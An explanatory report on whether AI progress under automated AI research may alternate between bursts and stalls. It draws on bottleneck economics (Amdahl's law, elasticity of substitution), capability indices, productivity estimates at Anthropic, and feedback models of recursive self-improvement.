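# Bursts, stalls and bottlenecks in AI progress under automated research

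## What would it mean for AI progress to come in bursts and stalls?

An AI system's "capability" is what it can do, in tests or in real work. For most of the field's history, people did all of the research that improved it. AI systems now do part of that research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026. People disagree about how this will affect the pace of progress.

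AI progress may repeatedly speed up and slow down. Research would run fast while AI systems speed it up, slow when it meets a step they cannot speed up, and run fast again after somebody removes the obstacle. A burst is a period in which capability grows clearly faster than its longer-run average, and a stall is one in which it grows clearly slower and later recovers. A slowdown without a recovery in the years under consideration is a plateau, so people in the middle of a slowdown cannot tell whether it is a stall or a plateau.

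"Non-monotonic" is the technical word for progress that does not move steadily in one direction, but it can be confusing because people may mean at least three things by it.

Capability itself can fall if a developer replaces a model with a newer version that does worse. The research institute Epoch AI, which gives each model a single score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), puts the GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023 at 126.2 and the June 2023 version at 121.9. The 90% intervals around these scores overlap (120.8 to 130.1 and 116.0 to 124.2), so the drop may be noise. The frontier cannot fall, because it is the best score that any model has reached so far.

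More often, the claim is that the growth rate varies. Suppose a capability index starts at 100 and reads 116, 118, 134 and 136 over the next four years. It rises every year, but the yearly gains alternate between 16 and 2 points, with an average of 9. Most of the argument about automated research concerns this pattern.

Some skills may also advance while others stand still. If models go from 40% to 80% on a coding test but stay at 20% on a test of research judgement, their average score rises from 30% to 50%, which hides the lack of progress in judgement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports a mild real example. Progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined around the 2024 arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside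 tools, showed no speed-up, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

Uneven skills also affect the growth rate. If research requires the skill that lags, research as a whole may slow to the pace that skill allows.

### How developers improve an AI system

Most of the debate concerns large language models, which developers train in two broad stages. In pretraining, a neural network processes a very large amount of text and learns to predict how each passage continues. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that led to successful attempts more likely. A task together with its scoring method is called a training environment. A typical environment might contain broken software and the tests that a repaired version must pass.

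Both stages use computing power, or compute, and so do the experiments researchers run to test whether an idea is worth including in the next full training run.

Developers can also get more out of the same compute by finding better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. By the paper's figures, algorithmic progress cut the training time for a model that predicts text as well as OpenAI's GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

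These sources of progress multiply. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, estimates that compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, hardware investment 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together these give 11.25-fold yearly growth in "effective compute", which the report rounds down to tenfold. If investment stopped growing, growth in effective compute would slow markedly but continue at 4.5-fold a year.

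That calculation treats the factors as independent, but they may not be. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that some innovations depend on scale, so developers would struggle to make fast algorithmic progress without ever larger training runs. Epoch finds this argument suggestive but the evidence shaky. If it is right, a shortage of compute would slow progress more than simple multiplication implies.

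Automated research is AI research in which AI systems do tasks that human researchers used to do. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work roughly by job title. Research engineers write and debug code, keep experiments from crashing and collect data. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas get compute. So far AI appears to have helped most with the engineers' work, especially coding.

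The more of this work AI does well, the faster research may go, and the sooner a better AI arrives to do more of it. People usually call this loop recursive self-improvement, though Anthropic uses the term only for a system that designs and develops its successor without people. The loop can start before then, in a weaker form, as soon as AI speeds up any part of the work.

A bottleneck is an input or step whose scarcity limits overall progress however much the others improve. Bottlenecks form where inputs are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. Suppose a company's engineers write ten code changes a day and its reviewers can check twelve. If AI raises the number written to eighty, the company can still merge only twelve, so an eightfold increase in writing raises output by only 20%. If AI can also do the checking, it becomes a substitute for the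 reviewers, and output jumps until another step becomes the bottleneck.

At Anthropic, for example, human review became a new bottleneck as the company produced more code. Claude now also checks proposed changes for bugs before they merge, which might ease such a bottleneck.

### Measuring the pace

To tell a burst from a stall one needs a scale, and a single benchmark (a standard set of test problems) is a poor one, because models approach full marks and the score stops moving. Epoch AI therefore builds the ECI from many benchmarks at once. It fits an S-shaped curve to each of them:

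expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. The institute estimates all three jointly from the overlapping results of many models.

A benchmark can show a stall even when capability is rising steadily. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2, a model at 140 scores 50%, a model at 150 scores 88%, and a model at 160 scores 98%. Capability rises by ten points each time, but the score rises by 38 percentage points and then by only 10, because it is approaching 100%. Epoch AI can keep measuring progress after models approach the maximum score on easy benchmarks because it pools them with hard ones.

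The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch scores only models with at least four benchmark results, and it refits the index as new results come in, so old scores can shift a little.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks several times, fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

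A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and the agent may finish them much sooner. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do everything that takes a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so a burst or stall in progress beyond that horizon would be hard to see.

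Constant growth looks different on the two scales. On the ECI it is a straight line, with the same number of points every year. The time horizon multiplies by the same factor every year, so in hours it is an exponential curve, and one has to take the logarithm to get a line. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of METR's horizon. An invented series shows what that conversion does to a slowdown:

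| Year | ECI | Points gained | Time horizon | Hours gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 1 hour | – |
| 1 | 110 | 10 | 4 hours | 3 |
| 2 | 120 | 10 | 16 hours | 12 |
| 3 | 125 | 5 | 32 hours | 16 |

In the third year, growth on the ECI halves and the horizon doubles once instead of twice. Measured in hours, however, the horizon still makes its largest gain so far. Anyone who claims a burst or a stall therefore has to specify a scale and give a reason for preferring it.

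Such reasons are hard to find. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increment of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. On this view, modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals, and a speed-up that appears on both the ECI and the time horizon may be an artefact that the two measures share. Epoch AI holds that changes in the slope of the ECI indicate faster or slower progress. A break on several measures is better evidence than a break on one. But the measures that sped up in Epoch AI's comparison mostly test programming and mathematics, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they covered unrelated kinds of work.

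### Easy bottlenecks or many hard ones

In August 2026, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described two possibilities in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology. In one, developers can easily resolve the bottlenecks to fully automated research, and better AI should then bring dramatic further gains. In the other, many bottlenecks remain and are hard to overcome, so even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts that suit AI would raise the overall pace only a little (a consequence of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science). Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to know which is true, but they doubt that fast gains on narrow tasks with checkable answers will add up to explosive progress. They support this view with a test of AI agents on the questions of two unpublished papers, though they call the test's findings tentative.

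For AI progress to come in bursts and stalls, bottlenecks must hold research up for a while and then give way, and they must do so one after another. If they all gave way quickly, progress would accelerate. If several hard ones held at once, removing any one of them would change little. So the number of bottlenecks matters less than how long each takes to clear and whether another then limits progress.

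Nobody can list every bottleneck in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor say that some go unrecognised because they are not yet blocking anything. The importance of good training environments became clear only when they proved useful for inference scaling, which means having a model use more computation on each answer. Companies did not see how much energy supply would matter until they had begun to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres.

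Both examples support the warning that more surprises may come, but they give weaker support to the idea that the surprises will be hard to deal with. At a workshop described by Toner and colleagues, an employee of a leading AI company said he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have made by himself. This is one anecdote, and some of the environments may be poor, but it suggests that AI can help to clear some of the obstacles to its own improvement. The same may not be true of physical obstacles, such as the need to build power stations.

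Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that the next surprise could come from the difficulty of dividing a project so that many researchers, or many AI agents, can work on it productively at the same time. In the past, a lack of research inputs has usually held technology back more. If automation multiplies those inputs very quickly, this difficulty may matter much more than it has so far.

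The claim that unseen bottlenecks exist is nearly impossible to argue against. As Toner and colleagues point out, when no major bottleneck has appeared, observers cannot easily tell whether none exists or whether the existing ones have not yet slowed progress. People who expect fast progress can likewise explain away any present weakness by attributing it to poor tooling that somebody will soon fix.

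Governments' scenario papers tend to group possible futures by the overall trend in AI progress. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) has headings for progress that stalls, slows, continues and accelerates. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups its five scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off. Neither set of categories includes progress that alternates between bursts and stalls.

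There are four competing expectations about the pace of AI progress. People who extrapolate from the past decade, when compute and algorithmic efficiency both grew at fairly steady exponential rates, expect smooth growth. Others expect acceleration because, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) sets out, the growth in research labour after full automation might outrun the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. A third group expects repeated stalls because they think speeding up one step of research often just moves the bottleneck to another, which then takes time to clear. The fourth expectation is a lasting plateau, as in Toner and colleagues' "fizzle" model, where AI does more and more of the research but the results are too meagre to drive further gains, so capability levels off relatively early.

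## Why can one slow step hold back automated research?

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. The researchers spend 50 of them writing code, 30 waiting for experiments to finish, and 20 judging and checking results and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the coding takes 5 days, but the other work still takes 50. The project then takes 55 days, so it is only 1.82 times as fast as before.

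Amdahl's law is the general rule behind this. Computer scientists use it to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. If a step takes a share p of the original time and becomes s times faster, it now takes p/s. Adding up the steps gives the new total time, and the overall speed-up is its inverse:

overall speed-up = 1 / (p₁/s₁ + p₂/s₂ + p₃/s₃ + …)

If only one step gets faster, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes. Coding takes half the time in this example, so the limit is 2. Making coding a hundred times faster instead of ten saves only another 4.5 days, shortening the project from 55 days to 50.5 and bringing the overall speed-up to 1.98.

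Now suppose that experiments also become ten times faster. The project takes 0.5 + 3 + 20 = 23.5 days, and the speed-up rises to 4.26. It can't exceed 5 unless the 20 days of judgement and checking also shrink. The order of improvements matters too, because speeding up one step helps more when the other steps are already fast. If experiments had become ten times faster while people still wrote all the code at the old pace, the project would have taken 73 days, a speed-up of only 1.37.

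Steady gains in AI can therefore produce uneven gains in research speed. In the invented series below, coding speed doubles every year. AI becomes good enough to speed up experiments only in year 6, and from then on their speed also doubles every year.

| Year | Coding speed | Experiment speed | Days per project | Research speed | Rise on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 100 | 1.00× | – |
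| 1 | 2× | 1× | 75 | 1.33× | 33% |
| 2 | 4× | 1× | 62.5 | 1.60× | 20% |
| 3 | 8× | 1× | 56.3 | 1.78× | 11% |
| 4 | 16× | 1× | 53.1 | 1.88× | 6% |
| 5 | 32× | 1× | 51.6 | 1.94× | 3% |
| 6 | 64× | 2× | 35.8 | 2.79× | 44% |
| 7 | 128× | 4× | 27.9 | 3.59× | 28% |
| 8 | 256× | 8× | 23.9 | 4.18× | 16% |

The rise in research speed stalls in years 4 and 5, but the team still finishes projects almost twice as fast as in year 0. If every project improves AI by the same amount, capability keeps growing at nearly double its year-0 rate. Capability growth would fall only if something else slowed it, for example if each further improvement took more research than the last.

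### When one kind of work can replace another

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs fixed amounts of coding, experiments and judgement. In practice, researchers can vary these amounts somewhat. If code is quick to produce, they can write a simulation instead of running an experiment, or build a tool that makes results easier to check.

Economists measure this room for choice with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which people raise the ratio of one input to another when its relative cost falls by 1%. At an elasticity of zero they always use the inputs in the same proportion, as with left and right shoes. Inputs with an elasticity below 1 are complements, and inputs with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes. A production function, which is a formula for output given the inputs, can hold this elasticity constant. For code (N) and all other research work (O),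 the constant-elasticity or CES function is:

Y = [β·N^ρ + (1 − β)·O^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is research output, and β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Y = N^β · O^(1−β), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function.

Thomas Kwa (2026), in a note published by METR, uses this function to work out how much faster research goes when AI makes each hour of coding g times as productive and researchers then divide their time in the best way:

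U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

With half of the time going to coding, the formula gives these speed-ups:

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding 10× faster | Coding 100× faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.82× | 1.98× | 2× |
| 0.5 | 2.31× | 3.31× | 4× |
| 1 | 3.16× | 10× | none |
| 2 | 5.5× | 50.5× | none |

If the elasticity is below 1, a slow step limits how much research can speed up, however fast the other steps become. At 1 or above, there is no such limit. Small speed-ups are poor evidence of which case applies. When coding is ten times faster, elasticities of 0 and 1 give results that differ by a factor of less than two, but when it is a hundred times faster, they differ by a factor of five. Estimates of the elasticity between researchers and computing power also differ.

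### Models with many tasks

Research involves far more than two kinds of work. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) treats it as a long list of tasks, all of them complements. People do each task until it is automated. After that, capital (computers and other machines) can do it.

Suppose that automation advances once and then stops. As the economy grows, machines become plentiful, and the flow of new ideas comes to depend on the people who do the remaining tasks. If the elasticity is below 1 and steady growth requires ever more research effort, technology ends up at a higher level than it would have otherwise, but its long-run growth rate stays the same. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the same advance would raise the long-run growth rate. Above 1, growth would explode even without further automation, because research could continue without people.

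Machines can also take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Growth then settles at a higher rate, because the same number of researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Fast growth therefore depends on a continuing supply of newly automated tasks. Aghion and colleagues simulated the production of goods, rather than research, with 30-year periods of automation alternating with 30-year periods without it, and economic growth rose and fell accordingly. They chose the timing themselves, so the simulation shows how intermittent automation would affect growth but isn't evidence that automation will be intermittent.

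They also give a historical reason to take bottlenecks seriously. Computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. They attribute this to essential tasks that are hard to improve, some because of physical limits. Power stations, for instance, have become only modestly more efficient and face a thermodynamic limit. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds, in a preliminary calibration to US history, that growth accelerates remarkably slowly even when machines do most tasks.

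In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) asks how AI affects the rate of progress per dollar of research spending. In his framework, this depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. He mostly models these bottlenecks by making overall output a harmonic mean of task outputs, a kind of average that low values dominate. This corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5.

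If machines account for a third of research spending, making them infinitely productive at the tasks they already do speeds up progress by a factor of only 2.25. If AI can do just half of those tasks, because the others need microscopes or particle accelerators, the factor falls to 1.44.

Taking over more tasks from people has a much larger effect than doing the already automated ones faster. Jones's benchmark for a transformation is a tenfold speed-up. AI cannot deliver that, however productive it becomes, until it does about half of the tasks that people now do. If it did 60% of them, it would have to become roughly a hundred times as productive, and if it did 80%, about ten times. The number of tasks that AI can do is therefore a better predictor of bursts than its speed at the tasks it already does.

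The use of the harmonic mean is based on a 2019 study in which Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated the strength of bottlenecks in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The typical field was close to the harmonic mean. But the study measured how the contributions of different people combine, so applying it to people and machines requires a further assumption. Jones also expects fields to differ, and allows that very capable AI could speed up progress enormously where nearly all the work is thinking, as in pure mathematics or software design. AI research is partly software design, but it also depends on experiments that use a lot of computing power, so his pessimistic examples may not fully apply to it.

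### What eight times more code implies

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (Elsewhere the same document gives the base period as 2021–2025, which affects the comparison somewhat because output began to climb in 2025.) The company says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, and Anthropic thinks the true increase was somewhat lower.

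Kwa tries to work out how much more productive the eightfold increase makes a researcher. His measure is the factor by which people would have to speed up at everything, including meetings and thinking, to get as much done without AI. He assumes that

- coding took half of researchers' time before AI;
- AI gives no help with the other half;
- a line of code is worth as much as it used to be;
- researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done.

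With the Cobb-Douglas function, the answer is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

The result hardly depends on the elasticity in this case. At an elasticity of 0.5, researchers shift time to other work as coding gets faster. They would spend only 17% of their time on coding, so getting eight times the code would require each hour of coding to be 23 times as productive. Overall, they would be 2.75 times as productive. At an elasticity of 2, they would spend 83% of their time on coding, each hour would need to be only 4.8 times as productive, and they would be 2.91 times as productive overall. The two results are close by coincidence, because the effect of the elasticity almost vanishes when code output grows by a factor of e², about 7.4, which is near 8.

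The eightfold figure also bears on Amdahl's law. If every project needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half the time, researchers could at most double the amount of code they had a use for. Kwa concludes that the proportions aren't fixed. He finds it implausible that coding has become more than 23 times as productive per hour, which in his model implies an elasticity of at least 0.5. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) offers a rough check, using a language model to estimate how long tasks done by seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026 would have taken without AI. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, below Kwa's limit, though the staff work at a different organisation and were using earlier models.

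But someone who is confident that coding and judgement are strong complements can instead conclude that much of the new code does little for research. Commenters on Kwa's argument made this point and added that a good deal of the code probably goes into Anthropic's products. Anthropic's own examples include work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors. The supervising engineer thought this would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but if no one would have spent four years on them, they were worth less than four years of an engineer's time.

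Kwa tries to quantify such objections. If AI speeds up routine code more than high-stakes code, his estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. Data from ten developers in an earlier METR trial suggest that it writes about 1.83 times as many, with a wide margin of error, and also correcting for this lowers the estimate to between 1.84 and 2.08. But he doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent rise in code per person, from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the following quarter, because AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began.

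His assumption about how people divide their time is harder to test. Coding with AI may be more fun than other work, and people can misjudge how much it helps them. In the same METR trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, which removes only one of the bad incentives.

Kwa concludes that researchers are probably more than twice as productive, with 2.5 times as a reasonable central estimate. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, also finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa reads too much into a single number. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. The square-root rule would then imply that researchers are about 1.6 times as productive as before.

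Other estimates are similar. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt put the figure at about 1.55, with low confidence, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. (Mythos Preview is the Anthropic model that staff were rating in the poll.) In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 2 in March 2026, up from 1.3 a year earlier. METR suspects that these answers are too high, and its own staff gave the lowest ones. Together, the estimates suggest that Anthropic's researchers have become 1.5 to 2.5 times as productive. Even the top of that range is less than a third of the growth in code.

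The effect on AI progress is smaller still, because research also needs computing power. As a rule of thumb, Greenblatt estimates the speed of the search for better methods by multiplying researchers' speed to the power 0.55 by computing power for experiments to the power 0.45. Researchers who are 2.5 times as productive, with no additional computing power, would then find better methods 1.66 times as fast. He attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better methods and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.44 times as fast. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents, and other values he finds plausible give overall speedups of 1.2 to 1.6 times. An eightfold increase in code might therefore make AI progress less than twice as fast, which fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI's effect on its overall pace was well short of a doubling.

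### Working around a slow step

The usual reply to Amdahl's law is that when coding takes less time and money, people move both to whatever is now holding them up. Benjamin Jones's 2.25-fold limit already allows for this. In his model, the limit would be 1.5-fold if the laboratory didn't move its budget. Moving the budget raises the limit but doesn't remove it, because the remaining tasks are still essential.

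A team can exceed the ceiling if it finds a way to need less of the slow step. In the earlier example, making coding a hundred times faster cut a 100-day project to 50.5 days. Suppose the researchers now write five times as much code, to try out ideas in small simulations and stop hopeless runs early, and this halves their waiting time for experiments. The project then takes 37.5 days, with 2.5 for coding, 15 for waiting on experiments and 20 for the remaining work. That is 2.67 times the original speed, above the old ceiling of 2, although no experiment runs faster.

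Running several projects at once can also help if the wait is for a training run that takes a week, because a researcher can spend that week on something else. But if the wait is a queue for scarce chips, starting more projects makes the queue longer.

Another option is to give the slow step to AI, which works best where a computer can check the answer. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of making existing AI systems faster and cheaper to run, a task for which companies already use agents productively. Code review is harder to hand over. Anthropic found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service. This reduces the work for human reviewers, but the company still needs them as long as the tool misses the other two thirds.

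Judgement may be the hardest step to work around, because demand for it grows as execution gets easier. Anthropic reports an explosion of ideas, tools and simulations from its staff, far more than it can pursue, so somebody has to choose among them.

Reorganising work around faster tools has also had disappointing results in other fields. Jones points out that a computer takes a minute to do a regression calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand. Economists have had decades to adapt their work to that speed, yet their understanding of the economy has not advanced nearly as fast. Unlike earlier research tools, AI can take on a widening range of tasks, so economists' experience with fast arithmetic may be too pessimistic a guide.

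Even a successful reorganisation takes time, and research can stall in the meantime. Anthropic suggests that organisations may get better at spotting and fixing bottlenecks. That would shorten later stalls, unless organisations fix the easy bottlenecks first and are left with ones that nobody knows how to work around.

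## Can AI that improves AI produce repeated bursts and stalls?

In the examples so far, AI's speed at coding and experiments rose on a fixed schedule. In a real research loop, that speed would depend on how much earlier research had already improved the AI. Cunningham and colleagues model this loop with two relationships:

C = g(A, T)

dA/dt = f(A, C, L)

Capability (C) depends on algorithmic efficiency (A) and training compute (T). How much efficiency improves each year (dA/dt) depends on its current level, on capability and on the number of human researchers (L).

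Efficiency therefore affects its own future improvement in two ways. Past discoveries can make later ones easier, or harder if people have already found the easy ones. More efficient training also produces a more capable model, which does better research.

The model measures each link by an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The elasticities along a loop multiply, and adding up the loops gives the feedback strength:

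feedback strength = (effect of A on dA/dt) + (effect of A on C) × (effect of C on dA/dt)

Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency directly raises the yearly improvement by 0.3% and also raises capability by 0.5%. If each extra 1% of capability raises the yearly improvement by 1%, the feedback strength is 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. If AI became more useful in research, so that each extra 1% of capability raised the yearly improvement by 1.8%, the feedback strength would be 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.2.

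A strength of one is the dividing line because the growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by A. At a strength of 0.8, doubling efficiency makes the yearly improvement 1.74 times as large. That is less than double, so the percentage growth rate falls by 13%. At 1.2, the improvement becomes 2.3 times as large and the growth rate rises by 15%. At exactly one, the growth rate stays the same. In general, if the number of researchers and the amount of compute do not change:

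growth rate ∝ A^(feedback strength − 1)

If the strength of the feedback from AI improving AI stays constant, growth can fade, hold steady or accelerate, but it can't alternate between bursts and stalls. Cunningham and colleagues call the accelerating case "self-sustaining acceleration" and use "intelligence explosion" only for capability that becomes infinite in a finite time.

### When the feedback changes strength

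Cunningham and colleagues point out that elasticities can change, so a self-sustaining acceleration may not last. In the invented series below, efficiency at first triples every year, and the strength of the feedback changes after each tenfold gain.

| Efficiency | Strength during the last tenfold gain | Growth rate (start = 1) | Growth per year | Time for the tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
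| 1 | – | 1.00 | 3.0-fold | – |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.58 | 5.7-fold | 1.7 years |
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 2.4-fold | 1.9 years |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 1.26 | 4.0-fold | 2.1 years |

Growth halves during the second tenfold gain and recovers during the third. This pattern isn't visible from the time each gain takes, because each takes slightly longer than the one before, even though growth is speeding up again by the end.

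Why would the strength change? Cunningham and colleagues think AI will very likely help with some parts of model training more than others, and that this will probably cause "growth spurts". In their example, training uses two algorithms whose computing costs add up, and AI improves only the second:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If each algorithm accounts for half of the cost, a 1% improvement in the second raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. Once AI has made the second algorithm ten times as efficient, that algorithm accounts for an eleventh of the cost, and another 1% improvement adds only 0.09%. Because of this effect, known as Amdahl's law, each round of the feedback loop may add little to the next model, even if AI is still improving the second algorithm quickly.

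An algorithm can also reach a limit on how much it can be improved. If a kernel (a small program that performs a basic operation on a chip) already runs at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most make it twice as efficient.

A METR experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues gives a small example of a spurt. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and the returns to spending on it diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about AI research in general.

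This explains how a burst ends. For another to follow, AI must start improving the component that now limits its progress, and then a third component must become the limit. Cunningham and colleagues do not model such a sequence.

### A bottleneck that gives way after a lag

Relief can also come from people, for instance when a company repairs a testing system that has been spoiling half of its experiments. In the simplest version of the model, yearly improvement is proportional to useful research effort, which normally triples every year, and there is no feedback from efficiency. Suppose an obstacle halves the useful effort for one year.

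| Moment | Growth rate of efficiency (normal = 1) |
|---|---|
| Before the obstacle | 1.00 |
| Obstacle appears | 0.50 |
| One year later, just before its removal | 0.75 |
| Just after its removal | 1.50 |
| One year after removal | 1.13 |
| Two years after removal | 1.04 |

A single temporary bottleneck produces a stall and then a burst. Growth partly recovers even before the bottleneck ends, because research effort keeps growing. Once the bottleneck ends, efficiency gradually catches up with the path it would have followed without it.

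The burst fades by itself, so bursts and stalls repeat only if new obstacles appear. Feedback makes the after-effects last longer, and if its strength is above one, a lead gained from removing an obstacle would keep growing. The timing of the obstacles is assumed here, as in the simulation by Aghion and colleagues.

### Does delay alone cause oscillation?

A better model does not improve research immediately. Developers have to test it, deploy it and use it to build its successor. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this delay, τ, in an equation for capability x on a logarithmic scale:

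dx/dt = r(t) · f(x(t)) · exp[Φ(x(t − τ), t)]

Here r is the baseline productivity of research, f falls as further progress gets harder, and Φ is the boost from the AI that existed a time τ ago. Burtsev then looks at a small lead or lag, ξ, relative to the expected path:

dξ/dt = −vσ·ξ(t) + vg·ξ(t − τ)

In this equation, v is the current speed of progress, σ measures how quickly research gets harder, and g measures how strongly extra capability raises research productivity. Harder research reduces a lead and feedback adds to it, so the lead grows if g/σ is above one and dies away if it is below one. This threshold corresponds to a feedback strength of one and does not depend on the length of the delay.

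Burtsev reports no oscillation, and a delay alone cannot sustain one in this equation because the delayed term has a plus sign. A lead half a year ago therefore adds to progress now and never subtracts from it. A sudden jolt can recur as its effects pass around the loop, but a smooth exponential eventually dominates.

Sustained swings require a delayed effect that counteracts deviations. In the equation dξ/dt = −b·ξ(t − τ), ξ is the deviation, b is the strength of the correction and τ is the delay. Deviations overshoot if bτ is above about 0.37, and the swings grow if it is above about 1.57. Overshoot also happens in a shower when the hot water takes a while to arrive. People keep turning the tap because the water is still cold, and then it gets too hot.

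Human reactions to AI might push back in this way. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by the research nonprofit Forethought, suggests that people might restrict AI research when progress seems too fast and lift the restrictions when it seems too slow. It compares this to how governments imposed and relaxed COVID measures. The report does not estimate how strongly or quickly people would react.

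Delay limits how quickly a lead can grow. With g/σ = 1.5 and a delay of half a year, even extremely fast research cannot make the lead grow more than 1.5-fold every half-year, or 2.25-fold a year. Just above the threshold, growth is so slow that Burtsev expects the change to be hard to distinguish from ordinary acceleration.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats progress as a series of steps. Each round of AI improving AI takes a "generation time", which may be months or years. The flat periods between steps resemble short stalls, but they end when the next system arrives, without anyone removing a bottleneck. Progress at the frontier would also look smoother if several developers released models at different times.

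Ord proves that capability can become infinite in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. He discusses an example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second one year, the third half a year, and so on, so that speed becomes infinite after four years. If no generation can take less than three months, the doublings speed up until they come every three months, then continue at that pace. A minimum generation time can therefore stop a burst from speeding up further without causing a stall.

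### Harder research and rare large ideas

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Steady progress in traditional industries has required ever more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take the evidence from these industries to mean that the feedback from past discoveries alone is well below one.

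If AI did all of the research, better algorithms could provide some of the research effort. In Forethought's example, a fixed stock of hardware at first runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Doubling the AI's efficiency lets the same hardware run twice as many researchers. If successive doublings require 2, 6 and 18 papers, they take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they require 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates.

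Forethought's returns parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It is 0.63 in the first example and 1.71 in the second. Each software doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so the threshold is again one, with doublings speeding up when r is above it and slowing down when r is below it.

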